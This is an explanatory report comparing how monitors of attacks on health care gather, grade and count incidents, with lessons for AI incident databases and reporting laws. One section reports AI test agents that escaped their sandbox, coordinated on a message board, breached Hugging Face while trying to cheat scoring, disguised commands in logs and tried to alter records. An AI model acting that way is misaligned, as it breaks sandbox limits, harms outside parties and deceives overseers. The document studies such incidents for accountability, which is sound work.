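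But few people can use this route. Haar and Sirkin point out that it can miss attacks on organisations that have no ties to the system, that nobody has encouraged to report, or that work in minority languages. In some war zones, local groups outside the cluster run the health services and international agencies have no access. A country office may also lack the time or skill to process reports, or worry that the reports will endanger its other work.

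Fear also keeps people silent. Ethiopia's health ministry said that in 2021 the war had destroyed or damaged more than 1,500 health facilities in the Amhara and Afar regions. No reports of those attacks reached the SSA, as WHO acknowledged in an article the following year. The authorities knew about the damage, since the ministry had published the total itself.

### Where the coalition's incidents come from

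Insecurity Insight combines several sources for the SHCC dataset. Its software, trained on ten years of incidents, searches public material in English, French and Arabic. Researchers add incidents from UN reports and from other databases, including one on aid workers and several on Syria and Yemen. The International NGO Safety Organisation (INSO), which tracks security incidents for aid agencies, shares cases from at least 15 countries. Smaller groups send incidents from single countries, such as the Amhara Association of America for Ethiopia and Mwatana for Human Rights for Yemen.

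This mixture of sources reaches places that WHO does not, but coverage is very uneven. In government-controlled parts of Ukraine, skilled researchers can document attacks without fear of reprisal. In the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, few people have internet access, and a nurse or reporter who publicises an attack may put others in danger. Information from Myanmar and Sudan often travels through emigrants, and governments can interrupt it by shutting down the internet. Some large medical organisations share nothing to protect their neutrality.

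Channels also change over time, which affects trends. Partner networks take years to build, so in the first months of a war the researchers have to piece incidents together from scattered sources. A local group may publish a large collection one year and stop the next, so the count rises and falls with the group's funding. Insecurity Insight warns that some apparent declines in 2025 may have come from closed clinics and cuts to aid. If a health programme shuts down, there are fewer staff to attack and fewer to report attacks elsewhere in the district, so the count can fall while the situation gets worse. AI incident counts could fall for similar reasons if a newspaper dropped its technology reporter or a company shrank the team that reads complaints.

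Insecurity Insight deals with this partly by listing the main types of source in each country chapter: edited media, personal contacts, aid agencies or other monitoring projects. With little extra work, AI databases could go further and record which channel each incident came through. A reader who saw a sudden drop in incidents could then check whether one channel had stopped supplying reports.

### Keyword alerts and chosen outlets

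The keyword alerts behind WHO's 2017 list and the daily reading behind Insecurity Insight's have nearly opposite weaknesses, as Parada and colleagues found.

WHO used Google alerts, which could find a story in a newspaper that nobody at WHO had heard of, but only if the journalist had used one of the chosen search terms. Journalists tend to write "hospital" or "clinic" rather than "health facility". "Medical personnel" covers fewer jobs than "health personnel", and a journalist may not mention a victim's job.

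The outlets that Insecurity Insight's staff read included the BBC and the *New York Times*, humanitarian news services, and newsletters that summarised local stories in English. A human reader can recognise a relevant event, such as a curfew that keeps patients at home, without needing the right keyword. However, the staff could find only what appeared in outlets they already knew, and repeatedly checking all of them took a great deal of labour.

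Both methods also relied on reports that a search engine or a newsletter editor had already selected. Search results depend partly on the user's language and past searches, and editors apply criteria that subscribers never see. Parada and colleagues call this hidden curation. Because both organisations worked in English, they could easily miss an attack that only Burmese or Spanish media covered. Neither list included any events from Myanmar, Guatemala or Honduras, although WHO counted all three as emergencies. Of the 287 events left on the two lists after filtering, 199 happened in urban areas and 48 in rural areas.

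Another weakness of WHO's list was its dependence on the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which records political violence and protest and supplied 83 of the list's 165 events, or 50.3 percent. Insecurity Insight did not use ACLED consistently until the following year. WHO's list therefore reflected ACLED's focus, which Parada and colleagues think explains why it included so many deaths of medical staff. ACLED's coverage at the time also excluded Latin America, most of Europe and East Asia. That may help to explain why the list had no events for Guatemala and Honduras, but it cannot be the whole reason, since Insecurity Insight found none there either.

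MIT's tracker and the OECD's monitor each depend even more heavily on a single upstream source. Anyone comparing AI incident collections should first find out how much of each comes from the same source. It would help if every database published the share of its incidents that came from each upstream source, as Parada and colleagues did for WHO.

Both attack monitors have since improved their searches. WHO's team moved in 2018 to a system that scans more than 13,000 sources in many languages, and Insecurity Insight built its classifier with free help from technology companies. The SSA and the SHCC dataset had fairly similar totals for 2018 and 2019, but Insecurity Insight recorded 460 more incidents than the SSA for 2020 and 1,981 more for 2024. It thinks better searching is part of the reason.

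Better searching makes the later totals more complete but harder to compare with the earlier ones. Parada and colleagues warn that new sources can produce a false upward trend and make less connected countries look comparatively peaceful. The AI Incident Database's search of Kosovo's local press is a small example. Many other countries probably have similar incidents in their local papers, in languages that no editor has searched, so the Kosovo reports don't show that AI suddenly became dangerous there.

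### Asking health workers directly

Some researchers and aid groups have tried to make reporting easier for people at the scene, most of whom are local. In an ICRC study, local providers accounted for 91 percent of 319 incidents, though international agencies had received most of the attention.

The best-known attempt was in Syria, where the health cluster set up a system called Monitoring Violence against Health Care. Elamein and colleagues described it in *The Lancet* in 2017, and Devex's *Data details attacks on health care in Syria in hope of change* summarises how it worked. When an attack happened, a brief WhatsApp message went out to a network of 293 members. An anonymous online form followed, covering the location, means of attack, type of facility, damage and casualties. Splitting the report in two was clever because a doctor under bombardment has time to type only a single line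 on a phone, and somebody can fill in the form once the danger has passed.

WHO replaced this system with the SSA in 2018. Ladadwa, Hariri and colleagues (2024), in *Health information management systems and practices in conflict-affected settings*, interviewed 21 people who managed health data in north-west Syria in 2022. They found that many aid organisations had limited trust in the SSA and that nobody there was using its mobile app, although it was easy to use. Interviewees also complained that hardly anyone visited the site of an attack to check a report. The researchers chose interviewees through professional networks and did not measure whether fewer attacks were reported after the change, so the study shows that people were dissatisfied but not that data was lost. Still, it suggests that a convenient app achieves little if its intended users had no part in designing the system.

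In 2016, the Syrian American Medical Society, a medical charity, let its data collectors in four northern governorates report attacks either through a questionnaire on a mobile device or by text message. *Determining the scope of attacks on health in four governorates of Syria* counts 200 attacks recorded that year, of which 102 came through the questionnaire. If the charity had accepted only the questionnaire, it might have missed nearly half of them.

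Haar, Footer and colleagues (2014) developed a paper form for eastern Burma with 33 questions about attacks on health workers, patients, facilities and transport (*Measurement of attacks and interferences with health care in conflict*). They tested it in August 2013 with 38 medics who had come from Burma to the Thai border town of Mae Sot. Many of the medics had no schooling beyond the early grades. A translator read out two invented incidents. In one, soldiers beat and robbed a health worker at a checkpoint, and in the other, soldiers burned down a clinic. Each medic then filled in the form for both incidents.

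The researchers accepted a form if it gave all the essential facts, or had no more than two items blank or partly right. By that standard, 33 of the 38 medics succeeded on the first incident and 31 on the second. The average time fell from about 23 minutes to 18. Nearly everyone got the date and place right, but only 22 gave the correct number of attackers, and only 8 correctly described how the first attack had affected patients' access to care. Most people who had trouble with a question left it blank rather than guessing. The researchers therefore replaced exact numbers with ranges and added "unknown" as an answer.

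This test measured comprehension in a safe town, with participants chosen by their supervisors, so it can't show whether a frightened medic would complete the form after a real attack. Still, witnesses reported well on what they could have seen and badly on consequences, which someone else would have to establish from clinic records. A form for AI incidents could divide the questions in the same way. Users can report what a chatbot wrote and when, and could attach the conversation. Questions about the model version or how many other people had the same experience should go to the company.

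### What keeps people reporting

The safety of the people who report comes first. The Burmese medics regularly pass through checkpoints, where a soldier might find the form. Several medics suggested printing the form only in the local script, binding it into the back of the clinic's register, or writing the answers on blank paper. Hyo-Jeong Kim, who led the SSA in 2022, told WHO's interviewer that good reporting depends on informants "feeling that they will not face retribution", and gave this as the reason for hiding names and locations.

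Reporting can be dangerous even when the recipient means well. Houssam al-Nahhas, a doctor and researcher at Physicians for Human Rights, describes a UN scheme in Syria under which hospitals shared their coordinates so that armies could avoid them. He says the hospitals that took part became more likely targets.

Long forms also discourage reporting, and minor events will probably be the first to go unreported. Twenty minutes is a long time to spend on a form for a medic who has just lost a clinic, and threats or delays at checkpoints happen so often that staff may stop thinking of them as incidents.

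People also want to hear what became of their report. WHO does not usually send information back to the organisations that submit it, and Insecurity Insight does so case by case. Haar and Sirkin call WHO's one-way system neither ethical nor sustainable, because partners have less reason to keep reporting if they get nothing they can use to protect themselves. They base this judgement on their interviews and give no figures for how many partners have stopped. Their judgement is still plausible, and giving feedback need not conflict with secrecy. WHO could privately tell a hospital that it had confirmed the hospital's report, or that three others nearby had reported similar threats, without publishing anyone's name.

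People who report AI incidents rarely face physical danger, but an employee may lose a job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a user may have to reveal an embarrassing conversation. Their incentives are otherwise much like those of health workers who report attacks. An AI company or regulator that wants people to keep reporting would do well to acknowledge each report, say whether it led to a change, and tell the sender if others have seen the same fault.

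### Channels for AI incidents

The AI databases rely mainly on press monitoring, which works best for events with a visible victim, a recognisable product and somebody willing to talk. It therefore suits a bus crash or a lawsuit over a suicide better than a faulty scoring tool that a bank quietly withdrew or a claim settled confidentially. Judging by the data on attacks on health care, rural victims and those who speak less common languages will also be underrepresented.

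User complaints can bring in incidents too small for newspapers to cover. The AI Act gives anyone who suspects a breach the right to complain to a national authority, and California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But people cannot complain about an AI system they do not know about, and even a chatbot user sees only their own conversation and cannot tell whether the result was rare or common.

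Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour, can provoke rare failures on purpose, so they are a good source of reports on near misses and hazards. But they usually depend on the developer for early access and may have agreed to limits on what they publish. Their tests also provide little evidence about what happens when millions of people use the product in ways nobody planned.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves, as Anthropic did with its four break-ins. These accounts can contain details that no outsider could obtain, but when disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which incidents to describe.

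The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is meant to make disclosure more regular. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026 and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. Such alerts could be valuable when several companies face the same attack, since each has an interest in warning the others, but a company has much less reason to announce its own mistake.

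Whistleblowers can supply what the company leaves out, including evidence that it knew of an incident and did not disclose it. SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A customer-support worker who notices a pattern in the complaints would have to rely on more general laws for protection.

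In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. On this point the law is ahead of WHO, because it entitles the person who reports to a reply.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

The AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 will therefore have little effect before those dates.

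Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classified as posing a systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines in days.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
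|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
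| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The short reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of its part in an incident. Under SB 53 the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and under the code it starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that does not look for incidents could therefore meet every deadline. The code partly closes this gap, since signatories also agree to check outside sources, including press reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and business customers to report to them. An entry in a public database also makes it harder for a developer to say that it did not know about an incident.

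Disputes about cause are likely to be a bigger problem. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. When a chatbot's user dies, the provider may sincerely believe its product had nothing to do with the death, and the provider makes the initial decision about whether to report.

### When only the developer has the logs

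Attack monitors can offer few lessons on compulsory self-reporting because they have never had it. Insecurity Insight notes that perpetrators provide information about an attack "only in exceptional cases", so it has to rely on what victims and witnesses saw, such as uniforms and weapons. An AI law that requires developers to report gives the state access to something like the flight records of the air force that carried out an attack.

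This matters most for three kinds of incident, about which more press coverage would reveal little. The first kind happens inside the company, with no outside witness unless the model reaches someone else's computer. For these, SB 53 also requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Incidents of the second kind look trivial one at a time. A parent sees one disturbing conversation, while the developer can search its records for the same failure among millions of users. In the third kind, outsiders can see what happened but cannot tell which model was responsible, as with the attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website.

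Even a well-enforced duty would leave gaps. If a developer releases a model's weights publicly, other people run the model on their own machines and the developer has no logs of what it does. Business customers may also keep their records to themselves. Most of what a developer does find in its logs will not reach the state, because the American laws set high thresholds for reporting.

Developers will probably be as selective as governments, which report an enemy's attacks on health care more readily than their own. A developer has much more reason to report the theft of its model or a criminal's misuse of it than a fault of its own. If so, the first years of compulsory reports will overstate the share of incidents caused by outsiders rather than by defective products, and a regulator who took the reports at face value would misjudge the risk.

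As a safeguard, the AI Office could compare the channels. It could take every death that the press has linked to a covered model and check whether the developer filed a report within ten days. If there is no report, the developer should have to explain why, though it may have a good reason.

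## Verifying reports and grading certainty

Reports of attacks reach monitors as unverified claims, and the staff who receive them are often far from the event. WHO's system, the SSA, assigns each report one of four certainty levels: rumour, possible, probable or confirmed. AI incident databases have no scale as explicit as this, although the claims they handle are often harder to check.

### WHO's four levels

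Meier and colleagues set out the evidence that each level requires. A "partner" here is an organisation that WHO has approved to submit reports.

| Level | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|
| Rumour | A social media post, hearsay or an anonymous form |
| Possible | A news report, or a statement by an organisation outside the partner group that somebody attacked it |
| Probable | One eyewitness account given to a partner, or two second-hand accounts |
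| Confirmed | A partner's statement that somebody attacked it; one eyewitness from the partner group; two other eyewitnesses who spoke to a partner; or the evidence for "probable" plus a photograph, video, satellite image, or police or international media report that clearly shows the attack |

WHO staff keep rumours in an internal file and do not publish them on the dashboard. According to Chatham House, staff are supposed to gather more information on possible and probable attacks. They can publish a confirmed attack immediately.

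Each country office has a designated person for attacks on health care, usually an emergency manager or the coordinator of the local aid groups. That person investigates each report and reconciles the sources. The WHO representative in the country must also clear the report before publication. Published accounts disagree about what headquarters does. Meier and colleagues write that it verifies reports before release, while Chatham House describes a cross-check afterwards. If Chatham House is right, a mistaken entry could be public before headquarters checks it.

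In an invented example, a Facebook post on Monday says that gunmen fired on a clinic overnight. The country office files this as a rumour and publishes nothing. On Tuesday a local radio station reports the attack on its website, and the office raises the level to "possible". The charity that runs the clinic also writes to report the attack, but the level stays the same because the charity is not a WHO partner. On Wednesday a nurse who was on duty tells a partner organisation what she saw, and the level rises to "probable". On Thursday a guard gives the partner a second eyewitness account, and the office can mark the attack as "confirmed". A clear photograph of the damage would also have been enough.

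Had a WHO partner run the clinic, its first message on Monday would have made the attack "confirmed" straight away.

### What grading achieves and where it fails

Grades let WHO publish a probable attack within days and raise the level later. With a yes-or-no test, it would have to choose between publishing early, with more mistakes, and waiting for proof that may never come. Grades also let readers choose their own threshold. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition took only the SSA attacks that WHO had confirmed for its 2021 figures, but an aid agency deciding whether to send a convoy down a road tomorrow might reasonably act on an attack graded only as possible.

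The main weakness is that the certainty level depends more on who supplied the information than on what it contains. A single news article makes an attack "possible", whether the reporter walked through the ruins and interviewed six patients or rewrote a press release. A partner's one-line message saying it was attacked counts as confirmation. This is partly reasonable, because WHO knows its partners and they would lose its trust if they invented attacks. But an honest partner can still be wrong about how many people died in another part of the building.

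The criteria also put local groups outside WHO's network at a disadvantage. The attacks they document are already less likely to reach the SSA, and those that do will tend to get lower grades. A researcher who tries to be careful by keeping only confirmed attacks therefore widens the gap in coverage.

Two accounts may also have the same origin. If two aid workers each tell a partner what they read in the same WhatsApp message, the partner has two second-hand accounts but only one source. Haar and Sirkin say WHO's rule for confirming attacks on non-partners requires "independent" sources. That is the right test, but an officer can apply it only by asking each person how they know about the attack.

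Readers cannot see any of this, because WHO publishes the certainty level but not whether the source was an eyewitness. WHO's method requires follow-up on possible and probable attacks, but Haar and Sirkin found it unclear what WHO does to confirm them. Readers also cannot tell whether an attack that has been "possible" for a year was investigated without success or never looked at again. Meier and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody independent had evaluated the accuracy of the data, so nobody can say how often a "confirmed" report is wrong.

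### Checks that vary with the war

Insecurity Insight does not grade certainty on a single scale. According to Haar and Sirkin, its researchers look for second and third independent sources, assess the quality of each, and contact trusted partners where they can. Written protocols for each conflict specify what technical analysis a report needs, and outsiders can ask to see these protocols. In Ukraine, the researchers also check reports against satellite images.

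This flexibility makes sense because satellite images are useful in a war of missiles and artillery, where damage is visible from above, but would add little where the typical attack is an arrest or a threat. Even for bombing, they often leave doubt. Physicians for Human Rights asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to analyse 15 high-resolution images of Syria because people had questioned four attacks in its records. The analysts could confirm two of the four.

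This makes it hard for readers to compare countries. If researchers apply a stricter test in Ukraine than in Sudan, the two totals differ partly because of the test. Organisations working in the same war also apply different tests. Chatham House reports that Physicians for Human Rights required three independent sources or two especially credible ones for each attack in Syria, and that a panel reviewed every case. The system that aid groups there used before the SSA required one report from a member of the group and one from an outside partner, so an attack could easily meet that standard without meeting the one Physicians for Human Rights used.

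WHO uses the same certainty labels in every country, while Insecurity Insight adapts its checks to the evidence available. An AI incident database could do both by defining one set of grades and writing separate guidance on what counts as good evidence for incidents such as vehicle crashes, chatbot conversations and cyberattacks.

### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the courtyard of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. People have disagreed about the event ever since, more about some parts of it than others.

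Nobody seriously disputes that the explosion happened or that it killed many people. Videos, photographs of the burnt courtyard and the accounts of hospital staff are consistent, and would be more than enough evidence to confirm both facts under the SSA's criteria.

The death toll is much less certain. Gaza's health ministry, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, first reported about 500 deaths, then 471. American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300, probably towards the lower end. Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the ministry's figure and thought it high given the visible damage and the number of people injured. A careful record would give the range and name the source of each number.

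Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli air strike, while Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group, which denied responsibility. The American, British, French and Canadian governments all judged that a rocket from inside Gaza was the more likely cause. In November 2023, Human Rights Watch reached a similar view based on photographs, video, satellite images and interviews. It thought the evidence pointed to a rocket-propelled munition of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and called for a full investigation.

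Forensic Architecture, a research group in London that reconstructs events from images and sound, disputes the Israeli account. It interpreted the marks around the crater as signs of a projectile from the north-east, the direction of Israeli-held territory. The *New York Times* also found that a widely cited video, which Israeli and American officials had treated as footage of the failed rocket, showed a different projectile that exploded well away from the hospital. That finding removed a piece of evidence for the Israeli account but did not show what hit the courtyard. None of these investigators could examine the remains of the munition. On balance, the published evidence favours a rocket from inside Gaza as the cause, but does not prove it.

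A single certainty level cannot convey all this. If a database marks the event "confirmed", some readers will think the 471 deaths are confirmed, and others will think the same of whichever culprit they already suspect. If it marks the event "possible" because the culprit is in doubt, it casts doubt on an explosion that plainly happened. The SSA avoids part of the problem because WHO neither collects nor verifies information about perpetrators, but the SSA still publishes casualty figures under the same certainty level as the attack itself.

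### How AI incident databases check reports

The AI Incident Database's editors check that a submitted article describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. The entry then lists an "alleged" developer, deployer and harmed party. The word "alleged" is fair to the companies, but it is used whether the evidence is a court judgment or an anonymous complaint repeated by a newspaper. The editors do not normally interview victims or inspect systems, which would be hard to do with a volunteer project's resources. An incident known only from one news article would be rated "possible" on WHO's scale.

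The OECD's monitor leaves most of this work to software, which can check whether articles describe an AI incident but not whether they are accurate. A large number of articles can also mislead, since forty outlets may have rewritten one news agency's story. Counting original sources instead of articles would give readers a much better idea of how well supported an incident is.

To verify a report further, an editor at either database would need the developer's logs and, for recent models, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Developers rarely share these, though one did in the summer of 2026.

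### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, using software tools to work through a task over many steps. They were supposed to work separately, inside a closed environment, but many found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

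Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and it told Hugging Face the next day that this activity was probably connected to the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not known for a week that its own agents were responsible. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the break-in, but OpenAI held the records that explained it.

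OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their findings appeared on 26 August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

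The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, found by a simple search for agents that used the main message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 distinct records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

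Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could pass by cheating. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The investigators checked whether the records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the records captured a little over 90 percent of it, because many had small gaps. This is a good check, but people who monitor attacks on health care could rarely do the same, because nobody has a comparable full list to sample from.

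The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the evidence. In more than 7 percent of the records, agents had deliberately made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Some agents also tried to alter the messages or logs afterwards. The investigators saw no successful attempt to change the messages or the records they relied on, but could not rule one out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough control of the system that stored it to make such changes fairly easy.

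Several important points still rested on OpenAI's word:

- that the records it handed over were unredacted, though the investigators noticed no sign of redaction
- that nothing critical to the incident happened between 26 June, the first date in scope, and 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised system and wiped the earlier messages
- that the internal research model was never intended for release
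- that other channels on the same internal system carried no more than about 5 percent of the agents' messages, which fitted the investigators' impression but which they did not examine closely

The agreement with OpenAI also limited the questions examined. According to a shorter post under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), the matters out of scope included how far the intruders got, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it investigated. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure either. The main source on these matters is OpenAI's technical report. According to the report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, staff traced it to agents in a similar test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. This detail is easier to believe because it is embarrassing and the company had no obvious reason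 to invent it, but outsiders cannot tell from the report what else the company's files contain.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders investigate, but they stand by their conclusions.

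Some readers thought these terms disqualified the work. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call it independent, and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. Another replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data fell short. The critics are right about the scope, which OpenAI controlled, but their case is weaker against the central findings, because these are unflattering to OpenAI and rest on a large body of raw records that the investigators tested for gaps.

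A less familiar weakness is that AI agents read most of the evidence. Three people could not read 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the records. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and warn that they probably missed other errors. In future, investigators could at least have another developer's model read the same records and compare the results.

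### Evidence that an AI system caused harm

METR's records were unusually good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. Most AI incidents leave much less evidence.

How an investigator can establish cause depends on the kind of harm. After a vehicle crash, engineers can examine what the sensors detected and what commands the software sent to the brakes, and rerun the software on the same data. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot caused a suicide. The full conversation can show what the chatbot wrote and how soon afterwards the person died, and running the model many times on the same conversation can show whether the reply was unusual. But to judge what the person would have done without the chatbot, an investigator needs evidence from outside the system, such as the person's medical history or messages to friends. Even with that evidence, the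 finding may be no more certain than "probable".

An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool can seldom show that a fair tool would have chosen them. But a comparison of several thousand similar applicants may show that the tool rejected one group more often. In that case, a database should grade the certainty of harm to the group and leave individual cases ungraded.

To test what caused an incident involving AI agents, an investigator would like to repeat the episode with one thing changed. Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into with the method the agents were told to use, and agents given such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Giving the same model only solvable tasks would help test this explanation, but the investigators could not do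 so with the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. One researcher also mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they joined in so readily, but the investigation did not cover the role of training.

Their explanation therefore rests largely on what the agents wrote while they worked. This is useful evidence, but it can leave out the real reason for an action, which the agent itself may be unable to identify. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had already called for companies to log such incidents and to trace the behaviour in the worst ones back to training and deployment. Such tracing would require companies to preserve the model as well as the logs, and to let investigators run the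 model under supervision. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, so this may still be possible.

### Four grades for an AI incident

Both al-Ahli and the Hugging Face attack suggest that an AI database should grade an incident's parts separately. Four questions would cover most cases: whether the event occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether the system caused the harm, and how severe the harm was. WHO's words could serve for the grades, with definitions that depend more on the evidence and less on the type of source:

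- **Possible:** an identifiable source makes the claim, but nobody has produced direct evidence.
- **Probable:** one party with a stake in the matter has produced direct evidence or a detailed account, or two sources who learned of it separately agree.
- **Confirmed:** somebody without a stake has examined direct evidence, or parties with opposing interests agree.

Editors would keep rumours in an internal file, as WHO does. They would also need two further labels, "disputed" and "not assessed". "Disputed" would mean that credible sources contradict each other, as they do over who was responsible for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital. "Not assessed" would mean that nobody has checked the report, which readers should not mistake for weak evidence.

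Applied to the Hugging Face attack, the scheme gives these results:

| Question | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody break into Hugging Face? | Confirmed | The victim and the company responsible both say so |
| Did OpenAI's agents take part? | Confirmed | Outside investigators read the agents' records |
| Did the agents' actions cause the breach? | Confirmed | The records show the agents finding and using the means of entry |
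| How severe was the breach? | Probable | The detailed account comes from OpenAI, and METR did not check it |

Severity is not graded as confirmed because OpenAI and Hugging Face share an interest in the damage being small. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and limited internal data, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also used outside specialists. But both sets of specialists worked for a company with a stake in the result. An examiner whom neither company had hired could raise the grade to confirmed.

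The grade for causation covers only the link between the agents' actions and the breach. Any explanation of why the agents behaved as they did is another causal claim, which an editor should write out and grade separately. The claim that impossible tasks played a part is graded "probable", and the role of training is "not assessed".

Grades should also have dates. The involvement of OpenAI's agents would have become probable on 21 July, when the company announced it, and confirmed on 26 August. In the meantime, OpenAI revised its public account, for example to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach accepts such changes if companies make them openly, because a dated correction preserves what they knew at each stage. A database could likewise keep each earlier grade visible next to the evidence that changed it. It could also show when an editor last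 looked for more evidence, which WHO's readers can't tell for an attack that has stayed at "possible".

A small team would struggle to research four grades for every incident. It could grade occurrence and AI involvement for all incidents, which an editor can often do from the articles already on file, and mark causation and severity as "not assessed" except in the most serious cases.

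## Counting events and people without duplication

After accepting a report as credible, an editor has to decide whether it describes a new event or one already on file. A mistake here can cause five accounts of one air strike to be counted as five strikes, or two strikes on the same street to be counted as one. The total also depends on what is being counted. An accurate list of attacks and an accurate list of the people who died in them can give very different numbers of deaths.

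### Incidents and named people

Insecurity Insight counts incidents, distinguishes them by place and time, and gives each one a number. If a shell kills three nurses in a ward, the incident's record shows three deaths, often without names or ages. For 2025, it recorded at least 128 health workers killed in Gaza in 95 incidents.

Many human rights groups instead give each dead person a number, and record their name, age and, where possible, how they died. Healthcare Workers Watch, which lists Palestinian health workers killed in the war, uses names and Israeli-issued identity numbers, so it can recognise the same person in two sources. Its lists do not give the date or place of death.

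Insecurity Insight has recorded 757 deaths of health workers since October 2023, the UN more than 1,000, and Healthcare Workers Watch 1,571. These figures can differ even if everyone counted carefully. If a bomb hits a block of flats and the press reports eleven deaths without mentioning that one of the dead was a pharmacist, Insecurity Insight has no health worker to record, but the pharmacist may later appear on a list of names. This probably happens often, because about 42 percent of the health workers Insecurity Insight recorded as killed in Gaza in 2025 died in homes or tents after working hours, where a reporter is less likely to learn someone's profession than at a hospital.

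If a list of names leaves out dates and places, readers can't use it to find out which month was the deadliest or how many people died inside hospitals.

The gap between 1,000 and 1,571 is also partly due to the figures' different dates. *Epidemic of Violence*, the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's report on 2024, already included the UN's "more than 1,000", with a link to a UN news story from January 2025. The same report gave the Healthcare Workers Watch figure as 1,200, and one chapter of the report on 2025 still does.

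Insecurity Insight is working with Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian deaths in war, to reconcile the two kinds of record using a tool that matches full and partial names across datasets. The work is slow because sources spell the same Arabic name differently in Latin letters. Some air strikes also killed several generations of a family who all worked in health care, so a shared surname and profession are not enough to show that two entries refer to the same person.

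### Which period 757 covers

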